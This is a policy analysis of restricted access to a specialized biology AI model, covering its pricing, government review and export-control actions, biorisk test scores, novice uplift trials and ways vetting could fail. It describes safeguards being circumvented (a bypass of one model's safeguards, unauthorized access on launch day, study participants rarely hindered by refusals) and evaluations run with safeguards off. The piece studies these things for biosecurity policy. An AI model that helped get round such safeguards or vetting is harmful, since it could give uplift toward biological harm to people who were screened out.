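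Suppose that a laboratory gives a model two million tokens of papers and data and gets 200,000 tokens back. At standard rates, the job would cost:

| Model | Vetted customers only | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | $16 |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Yes | $15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra for legal work | No | $30 |
| GPT-6 Rosalind | Yes | $45 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Yes | $60 |

The October price is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind to charge more for it. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 costs slightly less than the general model it came from. It also tends to generate less text, so the saving in practice could be a little larger.

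The GPT-6 prices look more commercial. GPT-6 Rosalind costs 50% more than GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive general model on OpenAI's list, and the cybersecurity model costs twice as much as Astra. The legal version, which is listed without a trusted-access requirement, costs the same as Astra. Among these models, OpenAI charges extra only for those that require vetting.

There may be innocent explanations for this, since vetting, monitoring and specialized training all cost money. OpenAI lists the legal version as a "configuration" of Astra, which suggests that it needed little or no training of its own. But OpenAI charged no more for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 than for GPT-5.5, even though it also vetted customers for that model and gave it extra training. It may have raised its price because the new model is better, because its costs rose, or because it had learned that drug companies would pay.

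GPT-6 Rosalind's higher price matters more to a small laboratory than to a drug company. A university group abroad that ran a hundred of these jobs a month would pay $4,500 for GPT-6 Rosalind, assuming OpenAI approved it, compared with $1,500 for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

Six Pixels predicted that the pressure to compete and make money would eventually defeat restrictions like the one on Mythos. Anthropic soon released a model of the same class, though it attributed the release to better safeguards. OpenAI has vetted GPT-Rosalind's customers for more than seven months, and it kept doing so after it started charging, when turning away a qualified buyer meant losing revenue. This is some evidence that the restriction is more than a sales technique.

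But OpenAI has not faced much competitive pressure, because Anthropic also tightened its limits on biology. OpenAI would face a much harder choice if a major competitor sold an equally capable and permissive biology model to anyone.

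## The argument that governments should decide who gets access

No federal law requires OpenAI to vet the users of GPT-Rosalind. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developers write the framework themselves. OpenAI can therefore change its access policy largely as it chooses. Some people who agree that the most dangerous models need limits argue that a company that builds and sells a model should not be the only judge of who may use it.

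Connor Leahy, US director of the advocacy group ControlAI, made the argument in the TIME article that Jaano Junction republished. He said that the government, not companies, decides how much poison companies may put in his child's drinking water, and that this is still the government's job even if people argue about how well it does it. Representative Mark DeSaulnier, a California Democrat, said more cautiously that the federal government "has a role to play". Peter Wildeford thought the government had a strong interest in managing the risks of AI, and did not see how government intervention could be avoided.

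Leahy's comparison is right about who would bear the harm. An outbreak would sicken people who, unlike OpenAI's customers, never agreed to its terms. A biological attack could also do far more damage than OpenAI is worth, and the company can't lose more than that, so it has too little financial reason to be careful.

The comparison is less helpful for deciding what the rules should be. Nobody can measure a model's biological uplift as precisely as an inspector can measure the lead in a glass of water. Lead is also equally poisonous whoever put it there, while the danger of an answer from GPT-Rosalind depends largely on who reads it. The rules on who may keep dangerous pathogens are a closer match.

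The developers accept part of the argument. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations and that no lab should make such decisions alone. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, which quotes the remark, suggests the motive may be commercial, because big companies that help write the rules can use them to keep out smaller competitors.

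### Testing, vetting standards and approval

People who want more government control may want testing of models before release, legal standards for vetting customers, or government approval of each release. A government could adopt any of these policies without the others.

If governments only tested models, officials would learn what a model can do, but the developer would still decide whether to release it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, already runs voluntary tests of this kind. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counts more than 40 evaluations by the center and agreements with five developers, including OpenAI. For GPT-Rosalind, a government tester could measure how reliably the model refuses malicious requests, a result OpenAI left out of the June system card. The public would benefit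 only if the center published the result. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency.

Under legal standards for vetting, OpenAI would still handle applications, but lawmakers or regulators would write the criteria. A rejected laboratory could see which requirement it had failed and perhaps appeal. Anthropic would have to apply the same criteria in its own program for biologists. Lawmakers would still have to define who counts as a legitimate researcher outside the United States, which Steph Batalis considers difficult. This policy would probably change the most for GPT-Rosalind's applicants, but it got much less attention in 2026 than the other two.

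If the government had to approve each release, officials would have the final say on whether anyone got the model. Rasser proposes a new agency that would have 30 days to review a model before release and a range of remedies to choose from. It might require a developer to patch a minor weakness, or to narrow access and improve logging if there were a moderate risk of misuse. OpenAI already limits access to GPT-Rosalind and monitors its use, so such an agency might have ordered something similar. But OpenAI could not then have dropped the limits on its own if they reduced its sales.

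### What the US government did after April 2026

Buntz writes that President Trump postponed an executive order on reviewing powerful models in May, hours before he was due to sign it. A little over a week later, after briefing the White House and several agencies, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind to selected government partners on terms it had set itself.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. He told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government would help select. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests. Section 3 rules out using these provisions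 to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took a much more forceful step, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It called the technique narrow and said it had revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

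David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the problem grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The government did not publish its order or its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

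The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. In the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought that Commerce was most likely relying on its power to require an export license by letter, without a public rulemaking. He found this authority plausible for a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, but much less clear for a customer abroad who only sends questions to a server in the United States. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorized the order.

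On 26 June, Commerce allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next general model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the government's role more mildly,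 writing that it had told officials which companies were taking part. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, after the administration agreed.

OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, it wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. A biologist who can't get GPT-Rosalind could make the same complaint about OpenAI. The company could reply that it gave GPT-5.6 its strongest safeguards so far but deliberately loosened GPT-Rosalind's.

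The administration did not publish the voluntary framework, which it says it finished on 1 August. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on 1 September to get information about the framework, including its legal authority and the companies taking part. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but does not trust the administration to do it in secret.

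On 13 October, Lawfare published an analysis whose title calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) points out that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. He had argued more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the steps together do, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will treat a request as an order.

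I find no better description of the GPT-5.6 release.

OpenAI had wanted an open launch, but it changed its plans at the government's request and waited for permission to release the model more widely. The framework is secret, so it is hard to tell whether every developer now faces the same process.

### Whether any of this covered biology

None of these steps was aimed at biology, and there is no public sign that officials reviewed or limited GPT-Rosalind. The June order does not mention biology, and the classified tests measure only a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Anthropic understood the complaint about Fable 5 to concern software flaws. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the government's worry about GPT-5.6 was also cybersecurity. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and opened it to organizations worldwide the day after Trump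 signed the order.

A biology model could still fall under the framework because of its other skills. If later versions of GPT-Rosalind inherit more coding ability from OpenAI's general models, one of them might cross the cyber threshold. Outsiders can't tell how close any version is, because the threshold is classified. Restrictions aimed at hacking can also affect biologists indirectly. GPT-5.6 was better than GPT-5.5 at long analyses of genetic data, but most scientists had to wait 13 days for it because of a concern unrelated to their work.

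Export controls could apply more directly to GPT-Rosalind. Just Security explains that the law Commerce probably used lets it privately tell a company that it needs a license for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. That category includes biological weapons, so the law might fit a dangerous biology model better than a hacking model. Commerce would still have to show that answering a foreign scientist's question counts as an export. OpenAI knows which organizations use GPT-Rosalind, so it might not have to shut the model down for everyone, as Anthropic did. But the organizations choose the individual users, so OpenAI would need their help to identify foreign nationals.

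### The case against public control

Critics doubt that officials know enough to make these decisions. Rasser, who wants a stronger agency, concedes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would need about $84 million a year. Reddie says companies may have technical expertise that governments lack, though the companies' commercial incentives can conflict with the public interest.

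The shortage of expertise is probably less serious in biology. The government has decades of experience with dangerous pathogens, and its national laboratories employ biodefense specialists, some of whom already use GPT-Rosalind. These specialists may understand biological weapons better than most AI companies do, but they would still need help from AI specialists to test what a model can do and whether its safeguards work.

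Rules can also go out of date. Some proposals would cover models trained with at least a certain amount of computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that further training can change what a model can do without crossing that threshold. A rule based only on computing power could easily have missed the extra training that turned GPT-5.5 into GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Regulators could avoid this by testing capabilities and updating their criteria, but they would need enough staff for this.

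The most serious objection is that politicians could use control over access to reward friends and punish opponents. The James Madison Institute argues that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool. The June order gave critics reason to worry, because the Pentagon was already in a public fight with Anthropic and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Conner imagines an administration giving a new model to one political party before an election and withholding it from the other. With GPT-Rosalind, universities would be the more obvious targets. An official who controlled the list of approved laboratories could use it to pressure a university over something unrelated to biosafety.

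Rasser thinks the June action supports his argument. The government acted on a private report from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and outsiders could not check the claim. He argues that a formal agency would be harder to capture than the process used in June, especially if its leaders had fixed terms and it had to publish its findings. Courts could also review its decisions. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

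Rasser's safeguards would make abuse harder to hide, but a determined administration could still appoint loyal officials or delay a decision until it no longer mattered. The danger grows with officials' bargaining power, which is small if they only test models and large if they must approve each release. Published vetting standards fall somewhere in between, because a rejected laboratory could ask a court to enforce them.

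### Existing rules for dual-use biology

American regulators already decide who may do some kinds of dangerous biology. Three sets of rules offer a comparison with OpenAI's vetting.

| Rules | What they cover | Who does the checking | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program | Possessing or transferring listed pathogens and toxins | Federal agencies | Public and private laboratories |
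| Oversight of dual-use research | Certain high-risk experiments | The scientist, the institution and the funding agency | Federally funded researchers |
| DNA synthesis screening framework | Purchases of synthetic DNA | The supplier | Federally funded buyers |
| GPT-Rosalind access terms | Use of the model | OpenAI and the customer | Customers, under contract |

The Select Agent Program is the strictest. Laboratories must register with the government and accept inspections, and the FBI checks the individuals who will have access. OpenAI's vetting is much lighter. A government that applied the program's standard to AI would be much better able to catch a dangerous insider, but it would have to screen far more people, most of whom never handle a pathogen.

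DNA synthesis screening is the best template for a legal vetting standard. Under a 2024 federal framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check the order and the customer. The government wrote the standard, and companies applied it to their own customers. Lawmakers could similarly specify what evidence applicants must give AI developers and what records the developers must keep.

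The research and DNA rules were unsettled. In May 2025, Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the DNA framework and 120 days to replace the 2024 policy on dual-use research. Both deadlines passed without a replacement. New versions may have followed in 2026, so the 2024 texts may not reflect what laboratories must do now. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also called for enforcing DNA screening instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. It was therefore willing to consider compulsory rules for DNA orders a year before it chose a voluntary framework for AI models.

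These rules apply to materials and experiments, so a federally funded researcher needs the same approval for a high-risk experiment whether or not they used GPT-Rosalind to plan it. The rules may never apply to someone who only asks the model questions. The 2024 research policy encouraged but did not require institutions to watch for risky computational work. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to set public standards for access to GPT-Rosalind.

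## How much a public release would add to biological risk

Whether OpenAI or a government decides who may use GPT-Rosalind, the decision should depend on how much danger a public release would add. People often confuse three things when they argue about this: a model's knowledge, which requests it will answer, and how much it raises a person's chance of success. OpenAI has published tests of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's knowledge. The June system card has no tests of which requests the model refuses, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much it helps a person.

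### Why a high score does not prove uplift

Developers can change when a model refuses and how its use is monitored without changing which questions it is able to answer. Evaluators therefore often test that ability with these safeguards switched off. The score shows what a user might get if the safeguards failed.

A successful experiment takes much more than a correct answer. A beginner has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong, and do the work by hand. On a benchmark, an expert has already written the question in the correct terms and included the relevant details. The material is also often tidier than what real laboratory work produces. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, acknowledges that benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations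 that are ordinary in a lab.

The size of the uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's High rating uses the tools of 2021, while trials usually compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. The right baseline for a public release of GPT-Rosalind is the AI models that anyone can already use, and the uplift over that baseline is probably the smallest of the three.

### OpenAI's six risk tests

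OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 six tests of biological risk and published its scores beside those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

The first two tests involved fixing laboratory procedures that had gone wrong. One had 108 questions adapted from a public benchmark. Each question described a published procedure containing a serious mistake, along with the result, and the model had to explain how to fix the procedure. The original questions were multiple-choice, but OpenAI made them open-ended so the test would be harder and more realistic.

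For the other test, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves and three questions on each, 156 in all. The procedures are not available online, so a model can't simply have memorized the answers. OpenAI designed this test to measure tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually pick up by doing the work or watching someone else do it.

The third was a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological threats, which OpenAI created with the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific and never published. OpenAI used the model's most common answer from 32 attempts, which removes many occasional mistakes, so a user who asked once would probably get a somewhat less reliable answer. The fourth test used unpublished questions from SecureBio about failed virology experiments. A question could have several correct answers, and the model had to select all of them.

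The last two tests were about design. In one, the model had to pick which of five similar proteins would attach to its target. In the other, it had to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would attach to strongly, and OpenAI compared its designs with those of a free program. OpenAI named thresholds only for these two tests. They were 50% correct for the proteins and beating the program 80% of the time for the DNA.

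| Test | Size | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing published procedures | 108 questions | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% | None named |
| Repairing unpublished procedures | 156 questions | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% | None named |
| Knowledge relevant to threats | Not stated | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% | None named |
| Virology troubleshooting | Not stated | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% | None named |
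| Choosing the working protein | 43 protein targets | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 550 prompts | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% | 80% |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 met its threshold for High capability but not for Critical. Readers can't derive this rating from the test scores, because OpenAI named no passing mark for four of the tests and the model scored far below the marks for the other two. The High rating is still unsurprising because GPT-5.5 already had it.

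The DNA result is somewhat reassuring because the free program did better than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in about six cases out of seven. Anyone who wanted to do this kind of design would have been better off with the program. However, OpenAI scored the designs with other computer models and did not test them in a laboratory.

The protein result is harder to interpret. OpenAI counted the best of four attempts but did not tell the model that only one of the five candidates worked. Someone who knew this and picked one candidate at random each time would be right at least once in four attempts about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), which is above OpenAI's threshold. All three models scored close to zero, so they were probably naming several proteins, or none. The low scores may therefore reflect how the models handled the missing information as much as their knowledge of proteins. A later model could score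 much higher just by learning to name one candidate.

For GPT-Rosalind-6 in October, OpenAI kept the first four tests and replaced the two design tests with four new ones, including two on predicting how proteins behave, so only those first four allow a direct comparison between the two versions. The June design scores had begun to look dated by November, when OpenAI published its laboratory results on GPT-6's protein designs.

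### GPT-Rosalind-5.5 against the public models

OpenAI writes in the system card that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology troubleshooting, but it scored lower on three tests in the same document. Two of these gaps are trivial. On the test of published procedures, the gap of 0.9 percentage points is about one question out of 108, and the DNA scores work out to 75 wins for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and 76 for GPT-5.5, out of 550. The virology gap of 2.5 points might be real, but it is hard to tell without knowing the number of questions.

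GPT-Rosalind-5.5's clearest lead was on the unpublished procedures, where it scored 9.2 points higher than GPT-5.5, answering about 14 more of the 156 questions correctly. On a test of that size, a different selection of questions could easily move a score by eight points in either direction. Both models answered the same questions, so the comparison is more reliable than that margin suggests, but the true lead could still be considerably smaller or larger.

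This is also the result that should worry OpenAI the most, because practical know-how that isn't online is one of the things a beginner lacks. The same know-how is a large part of what legitimate laboratories want from the model, so OpenAI couldn't easily have trained it to help them without also making it more useful to a beginner who intends harm.

GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on four of the six tests. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, set to do more parallel computing before it answers. OpenAI expected it to score higher in some areas because it had a larger computing budget and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had no specific training in virology. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Pro through its API without the vetting required for GPT-Rosalind. In June 2026, therefore, OpenAI's most skilled model for troubleshooting virology experiments was the public one,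 though it might refuse to answer.

### How errors compound

OpenAI explains its 50% threshold by noting that an experiment has many steps, and a failure at one of them can ruin the whole project. A small gain in a model's accuracy may therefore make no practical difference until its success rate at each step is fairly high.

If a project has five steps that must all succeed, and success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the others, the chance of completing the project is the five chances multiplied together.

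| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 90% at four steps, 5% at one | 3% |

Someone with a 50% chance at each of the five steps finishes about once in 32 attempts. The last row shows why a model that is excellent at most of a project may still be of little use. If a person has a 5% chance at one step, perhaps because it requires manual skill or materials he can't get, help with the other four can't raise his overall chance above 5%.

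By the same arithmetic, a small improvement at each step can be dangerous. If a model raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 50% to 70%, a factor of 1.4, the chance of completing all five rises from 3% to 17%, a factor of more than five. An evaluator who looked at each step separately could call the model's help modest and miss its effect on the whole process.

In real projects, unlike in the calculation, people can retry a failed step. With three attempts at each step, a 50% chance of success becomes 87.5%, and the chance of completing all five steps rises to about 51%. This assumes that the person can tell when a step has failed and has the time and materials to repeat it. A model that is good at troubleshooting might help most with these retries, by explaining why an attempt failed, which is another reason to take GPT-Rosalind-5.5's score on the unpublished procedures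 seriously.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best way to measure uplift is to give AI to one of two similar groups and compare how often each group succeeds at a set of harmless tasks.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Their research group, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A computer program randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on five tasks that stand in for parts of a virology project. They got goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and had to work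 out which materials to use. The AI models ran without monitors that might have blocked their answers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference was not statistically significant, nor was the difference on any single task.

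The researchers did find signs of a smaller benefit. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped somewhat, though it might have slightly lowered the chance of success on a single task, and it probably didn't triple it.

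A benefit of 1.4 times at each of five separate steps could multiply to about 5.4 times overall. That apparently did not happen in the trial, where the researchers estimated a benefit of about 1.3 times for the core tasks together. But only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a big effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. They had planned for far more people to finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed beforehand expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed.

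The participants' experience suggests why the models helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because beginners need to see what a healthy sample looks like or how to hold an instrument. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong technical details, and the beginners had no good way of noticing. The AI group thought less of the models' help at the end than in the second week. Those who used AI the most did no better on the easiest core task than those who used it less, and 40% of the group never showed a model a picture of their work.

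The trial may have underestimated the danger. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, while a determined attacker could practice for months. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. A skilled person might also get much more from a model than these beginners did, by knowing what to ask and recognizing bad answers.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The participants had a well-equipped laboratory and every material they needed, could try as often as they liked, and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. Even so, about 94% of them didn't complete the core tasks in eight weeks.

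The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, was one of the trial's funders. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main measure before they started, so it would have been difficult to choose a convenient result afterwards.

### A study with novices at a computer

Beginners did much better with AI when they only had to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to more than 17% with AI.

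The study's headline figure is that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate. This appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right with AI to the odds without it, and it makes the change look larger than the percentages do. Novices were right 17% of the time with AI, about three and a half times the 5% without it. That is still a very large effect, much larger than any in the laboratory trial.

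On a virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and only ten novices took the written tests. Those ten alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Only the 47 people who did the longer programming and problem-solving tasks were randomly assigned.

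On most of the tests, the models did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were sometimes making the answers worse. Zhang and colleagues think the novices hadn't learned to use the models well.

AI brought no benefit on one long virology problem, where the novices without it scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%. The researchers had given the key scientific paper to all the participants, but not to the models, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage. If they are right, AI helps novices partly by finding and explaining the right source, which a determined person might eventually manage without it. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single problem.

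In the study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of having had difficulty with the models' safeguards. Not all of them necessarily got past the safeguards, since some may never have triggered a refusal and others may not have mentioned one. But the result suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 did little to stop people from getting answers to difficult dual-use questions.

The two studies took place at about the same time and used similar models. The contrast between a large gain on computer tasks and a small, uncertain gain in the lab is the best available evidence that test scores are a poor measure of uplift, though it is imperfect because the participants and tasks differed. Neither study tested GPT-Rosalind or compared a specialized model with a general one, a comparison that anyone deciding whether to make GPT-Rosalind public would need.

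### Outside tests of OpenAI's newer models

No group outside OpenAI appears to have published risk tests of GPT-Rosalind. SecureBio supplied the virology questions for the June system card, but OpenAI ran the test. Outside groups have tested OpenAI's general models more extensively, and those results indicate what the public can already get.

SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model to perform at its best, but SecureBio chose its own methods. The new model scored about 61% on SecureBio's main virology test, where the expert baseline is 21.6%, and about the same on a newer version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. That was roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The new model did better than GPT-6 Astra on one other knowledge test and worse on two, and SecureBio saw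 no sudden jump in ability.

SecureBio also tested whether the model, working alone, could rebuild biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them. A version without safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published tools' performance, so it sometimes outperformed the original. This ability would be useful to scientists, but it also means that someone with a strong general model may not need a specialized one for long, if safeguards don't block the work.

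The knowledge scores leave out questions the model refused, so they do not show what a member of the public would get from Astra. SecureBio tested several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards, and all scored between about 59% and 62% on the virology test. But with the monitors off, OpenAI's update to the early version raised its refusal rate on one set of hazardous requests from 2.1% to 100%, though it hardly changed what the model knew.

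SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor from July, refused 66% of high-risk questions and answered 99% of safe ones. The strictest models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk questions. Sol and the two cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were all public models with a High rating in biology, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). By the summer of 2026, even OpenAI's cheapest new model had the same biology rating as GPT-Rosalind.

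### Skilled attackers and new threats

Nearly all of this evidence is about novices attempting what others have already done. The Critical level concerns experts who want to create something new, or a model that can do the whole job without people. Tests for this level are newer and provide much less evidence.

OpenAI tried out some of these tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, as the scientist and blogger Stephen Turner describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In one, the company Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory project the model could do by itself, from planning the experiment and operating the instruments to recovering from mistakes. The work was simulated, used harmless organisms and assumed a well-equipped facility. OpenAI says it has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result, so even a precise score would be hard to act on.

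OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of Astra without safeguards would suggest dangerous new ideas. They kept their prompts short and open-ended, as an attacker without special knowledge might. They reported that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and had trouble combining known ideas into new ones.

This is mildly reassuring about a model newer than GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but the panel had only two experts. OpenAI withheld the details for safety, which is sensible but means other scientists can't judge the conclusion. The experts were also imitating someone with little knowledge. An expert who already has an idea and wants help carrying it out would use the model very differently, and might well prefer one like GPT-Rosalind that is trained in everyday laboratory work.

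The biggest gap in the evidence is about skilled users. They may need a model's help less than novices do, but they can also make better use of it. The published trials can't show which effect is larger.

### Two ways to release GPT-Rosalind

The added risk depends heavily on which version of GPT-Rosalind the public would get. OpenAI could release it with the same refusals and automated monitors as GPT-5.5, or it could give everyone the permissive version that approved customers use.

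Releasing GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to the public in June, with GPT-5.5's safeguards, would probably have added little biological risk. It was about as good as GPT-5.5 on most of the risk tests, and GPT-5.5 Pro beat it on four of them. The main exception was the unpublished procedures, on which it scored better. A release in December would add even less risk, because the public now has newer general models. GPT-Rosalind-6 could be different, but the June results don't show whether it is.

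The permissive version would add more risk, because users would get answers that public models withhold. In SecureBio's earlier tests, GPT-5.5 answered roughly a third to a half of the risky questions. If GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answered all the rest, its public release would roughly double or triple the number of risky questions that a public OpenAI model would answer. The increase would presumably be smaller, since OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse openly malicious requests. But the questions that GPT-5.5 declined may be more dangerous than the ones it answered, so counting questions could understate the added risk.

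The laboratory trial showed that getting an answer from a model is still far from carrying out a successful attack. But even a very small uplift could matter. Suppose that 100 people a year tried to cause an outbreak, and that a public release raised each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. That would add one outbreak every thousand years on average. If each killed a million people, the release would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. These figures are invented, and the true ones could be much lower or higher.

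Even a trial with a hundred times as many participants as Active Site had could not detect a change from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Researchers can test whether a model turns most beginners into competent virologists, and they have more or less ruled this out for the models of mid-2025, but they can't rule out a small increase in the likelihood of a rare and terrible event. OpenAI's caution about the permissive version is therefore reasonable, although its published tests provide much less support for withholding a version with ordinary safeguards from the public.

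## Whether restricted access can contain the capability

Restricting GPT-Rosalind makes the public safer only if the people OpenAI wants to keep out can't get the same help anyway. They might get past the vetting, or a model that anyone can use might become as good.

### How the vetting could fail

OpenAI could approve the wrong customer. It verifies each business to catch front companies, but a real company that lies about its project is harder to catch because the reviewer has to judge a plan that the applicant wrote. If OpenAI approves one, it can still compare what the customer does with what it promised, and revoke its access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, counts this oversight as a main benefit of managing access. Checking users makes misuse less likely and also gives the developer a basis for overseeing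 how they use the tool.

Identity checks don't stop an insider at an approved customer who misuses the model under his own name. OpenAI requires customers to have controls against insiders and to limit the model to people who need it, but an insider may need it for his work, as a virologist at a vaccine company would. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio calls refusals trained into a model an important layer of protection, partly because developers may turn off classifiers for trusted users. OpenAI did something similar when it left real-time blocking out of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, so insiders are probably the weakest point in its access restrictions.

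A stolen account is easier to deal with than a stolen copy of the model's parameters, which OpenAI could never revoke. Customers must have strong login security and remove access that people no longer need, which leaves fewer accounts worth stealing. A thief who gets in anyway can use the model only until someone notices, and doesn't get a copy of it because OpenAI runs it on its own computers.

Bloomberg reported that unauthorized users gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it (*Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, 2026).

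OpenAI has not published the number of applicants, rejections or revocations for GPT-Rosalind, so outsiders can't tell how often any of these failures happens. The counts alone would not be enough, because zero revocations could mean either that OpenAI chose its customers well or that it missed misuse. A better test would be to hire people to submit false applications and see how many were approved, much as Anthropic paid outsiders to attack Fable 5's safeguards.

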